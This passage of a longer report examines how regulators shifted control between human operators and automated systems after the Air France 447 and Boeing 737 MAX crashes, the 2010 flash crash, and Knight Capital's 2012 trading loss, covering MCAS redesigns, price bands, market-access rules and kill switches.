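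The prosecutors argued that Airbus had underestimated the danger of the probe failures and told airlines' crews too little about them, and that Air France had not trained its pilots for iced probes. A company that wanted to avoid the same verdict would replace a suspect part sooner, warn its pilots and train them. It would have no particular reason to change how much of the flying the autopilot does, though a conviction could in principle push companies to give operators more control. The fines were also too small to give companies much reason to change. Each company received the maximum of 225,000 euros, and the two fines together come to just under 2,000 euros for each person who died. Damage to their reputations probably matters more.

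### Was operator removal at stake?

Flight 447 led mainly to retraining, along with the substitution of better probes. The BEA's list of changes contains no pause. Airlines kept using their autopilots, though in an emergency pilots had to wait 30 seconds before reconnecting them. Crew size did not change, and apart from that wait, neither did the pilots' authority over the software. A reversal could have gone unnoticed only in the share of flying that pilots do by hand, because the American audit shows that, for at least the first years, the regulator was not collecting the information that would reveal one.

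In terms of pilots' posts, the Air France 447 crash was not a test of operator removal, because nobody had proposed taking a pilot out of the A330. The crash exposed the drawbacks of automation that airlines had adopted long before. Proposals for single-pilot airliners did put the second seat in question, but they raise a different issue.

Pilots had already lost the task of flying by hand in cruise. Regulators could have tried to reverse this by requiring a minimum number of hand-flown hours or making airlines record them, just as pilots already had to make recent landings to keep a qualification. The FAA instead advised against quotas unless airlines had evidence to support them. That may have been sensible, since hand-flying with passengers aboard carries some risk and nobody had established how many hours would help. But any return to hand-flying then depended on encouragement, while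 new airspace procedures were making it less practical.

The crash was also a poor argument for having pilots do more of the flying. The automation stopped working when it lost reliable data, and the pilots then stalled an aircraft that was still flyable. The evidence is consistent with concluding either that pilots needed more practice or that engineers should build software that can hold a safe attitude and thrust for a minute without airspeed data. The second conclusion would have reduced the pilots' role further. Flight 447 is therefore weaker evidence of how regulators respond when the software itself is at fault and the pilots are trying to stop it.

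## The Boeing 737 MAX and the division of control between pilots and software

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, unlike in the Air France 447 crash, software counteracted the pilots' inputs as they tried to stop it. After the first crash, the US regulator told pilots how to respond and let the model keep flying. After the second, it grounded the model for 20 months while Boeing rewrote the software. Pilots regained some authority over one function, and the cockpit crew stayed at two.

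### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, is an updated 737 with larger engines that sit higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack, when the wings meet the air at a steep angle, these engines tend to push the nose up. The FAA (2020) explained in its review of the aircraft that, without a correction, the control column would have felt lighter near a stall than FAA rules allow. Airliners do not normally fly near a stall, but manufacturers must still meet the rule.

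Boeing met this requirement partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder to keep the nose up. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps, the wing extensions used for take-off and landing, fully retracted.

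The original version of MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Pilots could stop or reverse an MCAS command with the thumb switches they used to adjust the stabiliser. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the stabiliser further, regardless of how far it had already moved. A sensor stuck on a high reading could therefore trigger repeated commands, and the pilots had to cancel each one.

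Boeing also took away some of the control pilots had on earlier 737s, where pulling back on the column interrupted any command to push the nose down. The MAX suspended that feature while MCAS was acting, because pilots are usually pulling back when the angle of attack is high and would have cancelled MCAS. Pilots were not told about this change. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how Boeing removed references to MCAS and left pilots uninformed about it.

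### The Lion Air aircraft's last two flights

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. An earlier repair had left the replacement miscalibrated, and it read about 20 degrees too high. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes that evening's flight to Jakarta. As the aircraft left the runway, the captain's control column began to vibrate, warning of a stall, and kept vibrating for the whole flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down.

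The House committee reported that a third pilot, off duty in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew how to respond. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect electric power from the stabiliser motor. When he turned the power back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the power again, and the pilots trimmed the aircraft by hand the rest of the way to Jakarta. In the maintenance log, the captain mentioned warnings about speed and altitude but not the stabiliser or the switches.

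A different crew took off from Jakarta the next morning as Lion Air flight 610, with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots trimmed it back up. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, though they probably did not know why this helped. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command but did not fully reverse the last few, and the aircraft fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

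Indonesian investigators blamed the crash on design errors and a lack of information for pilots on dealing with failures in one of the aircraft's control systems, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). The final report listed nine contributing factors. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) summarised it as treating Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that would not have occurred without the other factors.

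The two flights provide the best argument in this case for an additional operator. The aircraft and the fault were the same, and the crew with a third pilot in the cockpit landed safely. This is only one comparison, and the third pilot may have known more than the others or had more time to think because he wasn't flying. None of the changes regulators later required added a third pilot.

### A written procedure, and a second crash

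On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring pilots to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser if a faulty sensor caused repeated nose-down commands. They were to move the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The FAA also told Boeing to address the software, but the aircraft stayed in service in the meantime. For four months, the main protection against another crash was a written instruction, without simulator practice.

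On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. The reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees higher than the right. The NTSB later concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. The captain's column vibrated, and after the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly corrected this, then fully countered a second MCAS command. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data indicate that they used them, as the directive required.

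The aircraft was still out of trim. The switches had stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the thumb switches, so the pilots could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand. The FAA later said the wheel took so much force to turn because the aircraft was both out of trim and flying too fast. The data show two brief nose-up inputs from the thumb switches about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the crew had turned the power back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

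The investigators disagreed about how much the crew had contributed. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) named a single probable cause, the repeated commands from MCAS after a faulty sensor reading. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* quotes that finding in full. The NTSB wanted the crew's handling of the emergency included. It also objected that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every MAX operator four months before the crash. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since the Ethiopian state owns the airline and the NTSB represented the country that designed and certified the aircraft.

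The disagreement matters less for operators' authority than it seems. If the NTSB was right, the crew had been given the information and still could not recover the aircraft, so the November directive looks weaker as a remedy. The captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s but had reportedly never trained on his airline's MAX simulator, so the crash does not show whether thorough training would have been enough.

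### Why Boeing counted on the pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not, and classified this hazard as "major", a class less severe than "hazardous" and "catastrophic". "Major" meant that the hazard was unlikely and could add to the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control. Boeing's expectations of the pilots influenced this classification, which determined how strict the safety requirements were and so affected how much protection Boeing built into the software.

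According to the NTSB, the classification rested on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the fault, immediately relieve the force on the column, and follow the memorised procedure if the commands continued. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume this. Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have. It did not simulate the failed sensor, so the test pilots had no vibrating column and no warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The three crews in Indonesia and Ethiopia had to work out what was wrong while all of this was happening at once, and none of them responded as Boeing had assumed.

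Boeing had some evidence of its own that pilots could be slow to recognize an unwanted MCAS activation. The House committee described a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to one and judged the result catastrophic. The session should have prompted a more realistic test, even though a single session can't establish how quickly an average crew reacts.

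The pilots were thus the backup for a single sensor, a demanding task, especially since they had not been told about the system. The NTSB compared the crashes with flight 447, where the messages on the screen had also failed to lead the crew to the right procedure. It recommended that the FAA make manufacturers test their assumptions about pilots' responses against every alert a failure could produce, and require systems that help pilots decide what to do first.

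Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the differences between the old and new aircraft small. An airline that already flew 737s could move its pilots to the MAX with computer-based lessons, known as Level B training, if regulators agreed that simulator sessions were unnecessary. Those sessions are expensive and take pilots away from paying flights. The House committee described Level B training as a design objective and a selling point of the MAX. Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines, the largest 737 customer, included a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

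That gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor extension of an existing system, because the FAA might have required more training for a prominent new function. Limiting pilot training saved money, but the safety assessment relied on pilots to react correctly.

### What changed before the MAX flew again

The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020. The agency reports that its review took more than 60,000 hours of staff time. The changes the FAA required appear in its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) and in its summary of the review.

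| Change | How it works | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor comparison | MCAS uses both sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time | Substitution |
| Limit on repetition | MCAS acts once each time the angle of attack becomes high; the pilots' trim switches no longer reset it | Substitution |
| Limit on strength | MCAS stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone | Authority returned to pilots |
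| Computer cross-check | The two flight control computers detect and stop each other's faulty stabiliser commands | Substitution |
| Display alert | Both pilots see a message if the sensors disagree by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds | Substitution (redesign) |
| Wiring and sensor tests | Airlines separate certain wires and test both sensors before the aircraft returns to service | Substitution (redesign) |
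| Procedures | Eight new or revised checklists | Retraining |
| Simulator sessions | Pilots complete ground and simulator training before flying the MAX | Retraining |

The display alert was supposed to be on every aircraft from the start. Boeing had mistakenly linked it to an optional angle-of-attack gauge, so it did not work on aircraft whose airlines had not bought the gauge.

The limit on MCAS's strength is the one change that clearly moved authority from the software to the pilots. Under the old design, repeated commands could move the stabiliser so far that pilots could not counter it by pulling on the column. With the limit, a pilot who pulls hard enough can. This could also be called substitution, since software enforces the limit, but it changes the outcome when pilot and software directly conflict. MCAS still acts without the pilots' approval, and pulling back still doesn't interrupt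 it during the short time it is acting.

To rely less on pilots, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew completed a procedure. The reviewers also found an extremely unlikely failure in a flight control computer that needed a prompt response from the pilots, and the cross-check handles it automatically. Pilots therefore gained authority over MCAS but became less responsible for rescuing the aircraft from it.

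Simulator training was a larger concession, because Boeing had worked hard to spare its customers the expense. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe tried out the procedures with airline pilots of varied experience and concluded that pilots needed the training, which became a condition of flying the aircraft.

### The controls that pilots asked for

The FAA received about 230 submissions on its proposal, including from pilots' unions, airlines, foreign regulators and the families of people killed on flight 302. Some commenters wanted pilots to have more control over the software than the FAA proposed.

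Some asked the FAA to remove MCAS altogether. It refused because the control column would then be too light to meet the rule on column feel. Others, including the British pilots' union, wanted a third sensor so that the software could identify which reading was wrong and keep working. The FAA answered that the aircraft could fly and land safely without MCAS, so turning it off after a failure was enough. The two answers are consistent because a manufacturer must meet the rule on column feel while everything is working, but after a failure it need only show that the crew can continue safely.

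Turning the software off when sensors disagree resembles what the Airbus did over the Atlantic, but it affects the pilots much less. This is probably the easiest kind of handover to get right, because the pilots are already flying by hand and lose only an adjustment to the feel of the column that they should never need in normal flight.

The FAA also refused a dedicated switch for turning MCAS off. Others wanted the cutout switches to work as they had on earlier 737s, where one switch stopped the computers' commands and the other stopped the pilots' electric trim. That arrangement might have helped the Ethiopian crew, who could have stopped MCAS and still used their thumb switches to trim. The FAA reasoned that the new software would detect most faults and shut MCAS down itself, leaving the thumb switches working, and that tests had shown the forces on the hand wheel were acceptable.

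The FAA gave a similar answer to pilots who wanted to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. It acknowledged that the warning's vibration was a distraction, but said that it did not affect control of the aircraft and that some pilots could not conveniently reach the breaker from their seats. It treated a request for a way to silence false overspeed warnings as unrelated to MCAS. These refusals are defensible if the new software performs as the tests suggest, but if it fails in a way that nobody tested, pilots will have little more to work with than before.

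### The 2020 law and its exemption

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, which would cover MCAS. It also barred the FAA, starting two years after enactment, from certifying a new airliner type without a crew-alerting system that distinguishes warnings from less urgent messages and helps pilots decide what to deal with first. This provision was close to what the NTSB had asked for.

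The deadline threatened two versions of the MAX that the FAA had not yet certified, the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10. The 737's cockpit still had an older alerting system, and replacing it would have made these versions different from the MAX aircraft that airlines already flew. Pilots would have needed training on the difference, so there was still a commercial reason to keep the cockpits the same after both crashes.

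In the last week of December 2022, Congress exempted aircraft whose applications predated the law. In exchange, it required the MAX to have an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing has to include both in aircraft built more than a year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and airlines have to retrofit the rest within three years of the certification.

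Pilots had asked the FAA for versions of both in 2020 without success. The ability to silence a false warning is a second power returned to them, and it came from a bargain over an exemption that Boeing needed. The bargain also tied the timing of the retrofits to Boeing's certification programme. At the start of 2026 the FAA had certified neither the MAX 7 nor the MAX 10, so the retrofit period had not begun. The retrofit deadline cannot fall before 2029, more than ten years after the Lion Air crash.

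### Did the crashes protect the second pilot?

The MAX returned to service with MCAS installed and two pilots at the controls. The 20-month grounding stopped the whole aircraft, so it was not a pause in which pilots flew without the software. MCAS returned with less power than before, a partial reversal for that one function that has lasted since 2020. Most of the other changes were substitution or retraining.

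Boeing had not proposed flying the 737 with one pilot, so the crashes ended no such plan, though they may have set back the idea of flying airliners with fewer pilots, as some people claim. In its review, the FAA checked that the new design kept the workload within the capabilities of a two-pilot crew, which preserved the existing standard without strengthening it.

The timing also gives the claim little support. Congress dropped a proposed research programme on single-pilot cargo aircraft from an aviation bill in the autumn of 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash, so opposition was already effective. European research into single-pilot flying went ahead after the crashes. A fall in research spending or in manufacturers' approaches to regulators after 2019 would be better evidence, but people who make the claim usually do not cite such figures.

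The technical response to the crashes could even make smaller crews easier to justify. One reason for having two pilots is that one can deal with a failure while the other flies. If regulators applied the MAX standard throughout the cockpit, so that no failure required a quick response from the crew, that reason would be weaker.

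## The 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital: new rules for automated trading

Airline pilots stay at the controls while software flies the plane, but by 2010 most American share trades had nobody in a comparable role. A trading firm's computer sent an order, and an exchange's computer matched it with another. People chose the settings beforehand and watched the results. Failures in 2010 and 2012 led regulators to write or enforce new rules for this kind of trading. Most of the rules added automated controls, and one led the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) to abolish a procedure that could put a person in charge when a share price moved too fast.

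### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The flash crash began with ordinary risk management on a bad day for the markets. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager with large shareholdings started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in prices. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Regulators did not name the seller, but according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, it was widely reported to be the American firm Waddell & Reed.

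The firm left the selling to an algorithm. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what followed. The algorithm aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule makes sense only if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second and seldom holds anything for long. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

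Within the previous year, the same fund manager had sold as many contracts in a day by combining manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The comparison suggests that a person's involvement would have slowed the 6 May sale, but a price limit in the algorithm would have slowed it too, and the market may have been calmer on the earlier occasion.

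*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), by a senior SEC adviser who had worked on the investigation, describes how the buyers disappeared. At the start of the day, traders were offering to buy about 100,000 E-Mini contracts at various prices. The total fell below 50,000 by mid-afternoon, to 15,000 by 2:40 and to 1,000 about four minutes later. Firms that looked only at the best prices on offer would have missed this, because the number of contracts on offer close to the current price had held steady for most of the day. The futures price fell by 5 per cent in five minutes.

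Software also stopped the fall. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's safeguard paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to rise. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling, and it sold about half of its contracts after 2:45, as the market recovered. The pause apparently gave buyers' software enough time to return, though five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is happening.

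### Why the buyers of shares withdrew

A separate crisis hit the stock market a few minutes later, after the futures price had started to recover. SEC staff interviewed the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares, and Berman reported that many had cut back or stopped because prices were moving too fast and they were reaching their own limits on risk and losses. They also could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or the result of a data fault, which would have made trading unsafe. Many did not want to trade even if the prices were real.

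Some of these firms had software that paused automatically so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation. According to the joint report, some went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few of their shares, because trading volume had risen nearly tenfold. This brief reversal, under very difficult conditions, failed because the firms employed enough people to supervise the software but too few to replace it.

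Even Procter & Gamble, one of the largest American companies, had few buyers left for its shares. At one point they were down 23 per cent, and Berman calculated that about $25 million would have bought all the shares on sale at that price. Nobody came forward, and a minute later the shares were down 36 per cent. Within five minutes they had risen by more than 25 per cent.

Other shares traded at one cent. Market makers, firms that commit to quoting both a buying and a selling price for a share, could meet that duty with "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at a cent or to sell at $100,000. These were never meant to lead to a trade, but when the realistic quotes vanished, the exchanges' software matched customers' orders with them. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled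 them.

The cause remains in dispute. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts made up little more than 1 per cent of that day's trading in the E-Mini. Others blamed high-frequency traders for deliberately overloading the exchanges with quotes. Berman said the evidence supported neither that theory nor the opposite one, that these firms steadied prices, because they took about as much from the pool of available orders that day as they added to it. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in west London, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but his plea does not establish how much his orders mattered, since many others were also selling that day.

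### Liquidity replenishment points

The NYSE had been able to slow trading in fast-moving shares since 2006, when it introduced liquidity replenishment points (LRPs), price limits that its software set around each share's recent price. If the price moved quickly enough to reach a limit, the exchange stopped matching orders automatically and switched that share to an auction to give new buyers or sellers time to arrive. Trading in a significant number of NYSE shares stopped and started in this way on 6 May.

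A person ran part of this auction. Software set the limits and determined when to stop, and it could restart automatic trading by itself within seconds if no unmatched orders stood in the way. If many more people wanted to sell than to buy, the designated market maker, a firm with staff on the exchange floor that had to keep trading in the share orderly, could step in. Its staff could "gap the quote" by publishing a deliberately wide pair of buying and selling prices to show that orders were out of balance. No order could trade automatically against a gapped quote, which gave other traders time to send orders on the other side or cancel their own.

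The exchange described gapping as a manual process in the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2015). The policy dated from 1994, before most trading was automated, and the exchange had updated it as recently as January 2010. So the market maker's staff had authority, including over how wide to set the prices, but only in cases that the software had stopped and could not clear. On 6 May they probably had little time for each one, because a handful of firms covered the whole exchange and many shares hit their limits within minutes.

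### Did the NYSE's pauses help?

In a filing published in the Federal Register (2013), the NYSE argued that LRPs had moderated the crash for its customers, citing the lack of erroneous trades on its own exchange. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an exchange that has stopped automatic trading in a share is unlikely to record a trade at one cent, and the filing could not show what happened to the orders that went elsewhere. The NYSE also had a commercial interest in defending LRPs, which it called "a key selling point" to investors and listed companies.

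In the United States, the same share trades on many exchanges, and an exchange must normally respect a better price displayed on another. The NYSE's prices lost that protection during an LRP, so other exchanges could ignore them and orders could go elsewhere. CME Group argued that this made things worse, citing three shares that kept falling as orders moved to venues that did not pause with the NYSE and may have had fewer buyers.

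| Share | NYSE pause began | Lowest price | Time of lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | 2:45:52 | $39.37 | 2:47:15 |
| 3M | 2:50:36 | $67.98 | 2:45:47 |
| Accenture | 2:46:10 | $0.01 | 2:47:54 |

Two of the three fit the argument. Procter & Gamble reached its lowest price 83 seconds after the NYSE paused, and Accenture 104 seconds after. But 3M had reached its lowest price almost five minutes before its pause, so the pause can't have caused it. The other two cases don't show that the pauses were to blame either, since a share that falls fast enough to trigger an LRP is likely to keep falling for a while anyway. CME Group also had an interest in blaming the share exchanges, because that drew attention away from the futures market where the fall began. *"Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010* (2011), an article in the *Review of Futures Markets*, gives the same times for the pauses,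 but it isn't independent confirmation because it thanks a CME employee for his help.

Berman's interviews are some evidence against the theory that LRPs did harm. The investigators expected to hear a lot about the pauses, but firms told them that LRPs had neither disrupted their order routing nor stopped them from trading. The firms did treat the number of pauses as a sign that the market was in trouble. However, these were large firms with their own routing software, and a small investor's order could have fared worse.

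Berman thought the problem was that every firm and exchange had a different pause, triggered at a different moment. He compared this to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and half is sitting, so that many people can't see. His argument supported a single pause that applied everywhere, but it did not settle whether a person or a computer should run the auction during that pause.

### Price bands replace the auction

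After the flash crash, regulators chose to have a computer decide when to pause trading. Two weeks after the crash, the SEC chairman told Congress that the agency was working with the exchanges on a limit to how far a share's price could move before trading in it paused. That summer, the exchanges began a trial in which a price move of 10 per cent within five minutes paused trading in a share on every exchange at once. The trial began with the companies in the S&P 500 and soon covered the thousand largest. Berman said that about a dozen shares triggered a pause in the first months.

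These pauses were crude, because a single mistaken trade could stop a share, so in 2012 the SEC approved a more refined system, the Limit Up-Limit Down Plan. Software calculates a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5 per cent either way for a large company, and exchanges may not trade outside it. If the share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, the exchange where it is listed pauses trading everywhere for five minutes and then holds an auction to restart trading. A separate set of circuit breakers, which dates from the 1987 crash, halts trading when the whole market falls. They had not operated on 6 May because the fall stopped just short of the 10 per cent then required. The SEC lowered the first threshold to 7 per cent of the S&P 500, and in March 2020 the new circuit breakers halted the entire market on four days.

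The SEC expected exchanges to give up their own safeguards once the price bands were working, because keeping both could create "unnecessary complexity". The NYSE complied, but in the April 2013 filing that ended LRPs for the largest shares, it objected "respectfully, but strenuously". It argued that nobody had shown that the two systems would conflict, and that the trial of the price bands was an ideal opportunity to test them together. LRPs had narrower limits than the new bands, so they would have taken effect earlier, and only on the NYSE, while other exchanges kept trading. The exchange also accused the SEC of making all markets work the same way, contrary to what Congress intended.

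The price bands replaced LRPs from 8 April 2013. In the first phase, the bands applied only between 9:45 a.m. and 3:30 p.m., so the largest shares had neither safeguard in the first 15 minutes and last half hour of trading, which are busy periods. In a filing of 31 May, published in June (Federal Register, 2013), the NYSE brought LRPs back for both periods as a temporary measure, and it expected to finish the change within three weeks. The measure ended as the bands spread to the remaining hours and shares, a process that finished on 24 February 2014.

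In January 2015 the NYSE filed to delete its remaining LRPs, which by then covered only rights and warrants. These securities give their holders the option to buy shares later, and the price bands did not cover them. In the same filing the exchange abolished the gap quote, and with it the market maker's manual procedure. It replaced them with "trading collars", which automatically cancel any part of an order that would trade too far from the best price on any exchange. The permitted distance is 10 per cent for shares up to $25, 5 per cent up to $50 and 3 per cent above that. If a share's best selling price was $25.01, for example, an order to buy could not trade above $26.26.

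Of the four outcomes, this was a substitution, and it also took authority from people. The procedure the NYSE lost was one of the few in which software stopped and a person on the floor had a say in what happened next. The SEC wanted one set of rules for all exchanges, most of which had no floor, and removing that person's role was a side effect.

The one role people kept is that of the designated market maker, who still takes part in the auction that reopens an NYSE share after the price bands pause it for five minutes. This happens less often than it did under LRPs because the bands are wider. The next big test came on 24 August 2015, when there were nearly 1,300 pauses in about 470 shares and exchange-traded funds, mostly soon after the market opened. Many of the funds paused repeatedly, as each reopening led to another sharp move. The exchanges responded by changing the reopening rules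 so that auctions widen their permitted prices step by step until enough orders match.

The crash was not the only cause of this, because the floor was already losing business. SEC figures show that the NYSE handled 79 per cent of trading in its listed shares in January 2005 and 25 per cent in October 2009. A procedure that protected a quarter of the trading in a share might not have survived even without the crash.

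### A duty to keep quoting

Regulators could instead have required trading firms to stay in the market when prices fall. In January 2010, before the crash, the SEC asked for comments on whether high-frequency firms should have duties like those of the old floor specialists, whose job was to buy when nobody else would. After the crash, a committee advising the two regulators recommended that the SEC look for incentives or rules to encourage market makers to quote prices reasonably related to the market.

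The SEC adopted the mildest version. In November 2010 it approved exchange rules that banned stub quotes and required market makers' quotes to stay within a set distance of the best price, 8 per cent for the largest companies during most of the day. The rules stopped trades at one cent but don't oblige anyone to try to stop a price from falling. A market maker can quote 8 per cent below the best price, buy a few shares, and then quote 8 per cent below the new price. Nine of these steps would cut the price by more than half.

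Market makers could comply with the rule without people adjusting their quotes. By early 2013 several exchanges, including Nasdaq, offered a "market maker peg order", which automatically moves a firm's quote to keep it within the permitted distance.

European Union law went further in 2018, requiring firms whose algorithms make markets to sign an agreement with each trading venue and to quote for at least half of the trading day. The duty lapses in exceptional circumstances, including extreme volatility. A stronger American duty would have had the same weakness. Firms that can't tell whether prices are real will lose money if they must trade on them, so regulators either allow them to stop in a crisis or risk driving them out of the business. Berman thought better data would do more to keep firms trading, and he promoted a single database of all orders that regulators could use to reconstruct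 events.

### How Knight Capital's router went wrong

Knight's loss on 1 August 2012 came from a single firm's mistake, so a price band could not have prevented all of it. A technician had copied the new code, written for an NYSE programme that opened that morning, to only seven of eight servers. The code reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the switch still turned on the old function.

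That function split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that made the function stop, and had not retested the function. Each customer order that reached the eighth server therefore produced an endless stream of orders. The resulting trades were in 154 stocks, according to the SEC's order. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

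Knight's staff made the problem worse while looking for its cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so all eight then ran the old function. This weakens the argument that Knight needed a person with more authority, because the staff already had full authority over the servers but misunderstood the fault.

An automatic limit on the firm's positions would have been quicker than a person. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The positions grew by roughly $150 million a minute on average, so they would have reached the limit in about a second. Even if a person had noticed after only a minute, the positions would already have been about 75 times the limit.

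The SEC likewise wanted Knight to depend less on human operators. When it announced its charges in October 2013, the first missing control it listed was one that would compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary for clients by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the regulator also faulted Knight for relying on people rather than automated alerts to monitor its financial exposure, and for having no control to halt a malfunctioning system.

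But the SEC did want people involved at two points. It criticised Knight for not requiring a second technician to review new code before it went live, and for giving staff no guidance on responding to a serious fault. The review would have required a person's approval at a sensible point, since someone can compare eight servers the evening before but cannot check millions of orders in the time available. The e-mails that nobody acted on had also arrived in time for an operator to fix the problem.

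Knight paid a $12 million penalty, under 3 per cent of its loss. The loss did much more damage than the penalty. Within days the firm needed a $400 million rescue from outside investors, and in 2013 it merged with Getco, a high-frequency trading firm.

### Market access, systems rules and kill switches

Knight had broken a rule that was already in force. The market access rule requires any broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders above preset limits on credit and capital. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it that November, and it took effect in 2011. The SEC's case against Knight was its first enforcement of the rule. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the firm's controls comply, which makes one named person responsible for software that sends orders too fast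 for anyone to read. Knight's certificate was defective because it said only that the firm had processes for complying.

The rule's history weakens the idea that regulators respond to an accident with whatever measures seem necessary afterward. The SEC was already working on the rule before the flash crash, and the controls it required, which would have stopped Knight's router, had been mandatory for a year when the router failed. The crash mostly gave the SEC a reason to finish the rule, and Knight's failure gave it a reason to enforce it.

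The next rule, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, is better evidence that failures led to regulation. The SEC proposed it in March 2013, seven months after Knight's loss, and adopted it in November 2014. It requires exchanges, clearing houses and large alternative trading venues to test their systems, plan for breakdowns and report them. It would not have covered Knight's faulty router because, as WilmerHale noted, it did not apply to brokers in general. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

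Exchanges also introduced "kill switches", which cancel all of a firm's orders and block new ones. A person can usually press the switch, and many exchanges let firms set a limit at which it triggers automatically. The switch strengthens the operator's ability to take over, since Knight's staff had no quick way to stop everything, but it does not help the operator decide when to press it. In the United States, the CFTC proposed making kill switches compulsory for automated futures trading in 2015 but abandoned the plan in 2020 in favour of general principles. European Union law has required them since 2018.

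The European law also contains the clearest requirement for a human operator in automated trading. While an algorithm is trading, the trader in charge of it and separate risk staff must monitor it in real time, and their systems must produce alerts within five seconds of a problem. Most firms already employed such people, so the law mainly protects existing posts, and it lets the software trade without human approval. In the United States, the brokers' self-regulatory body took a milder step, closest to retraining, in 2017, when it began requiring people who design trading algorithms to pass the same examination as traders.

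### A trader who clicked past 711 warnings

A mistaken trade at Citigroup in London shows how an approval step can fail when the person treats it as a formality. On 2 May 2022 a trader who wanted to sell $58 million worth of shares typed that figure into the field for the number of units instead of the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion.

The bank's system displayed a pop-up window with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the system let the trader dismiss the window without reading the rest. Other controls then blocked $255 billion of the basket. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell gradually through the day, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader noticed and cancelled the order. Share prices fell briefly across Europe, most sharply in Sweden, and the mistake cost the bank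 $48 million.

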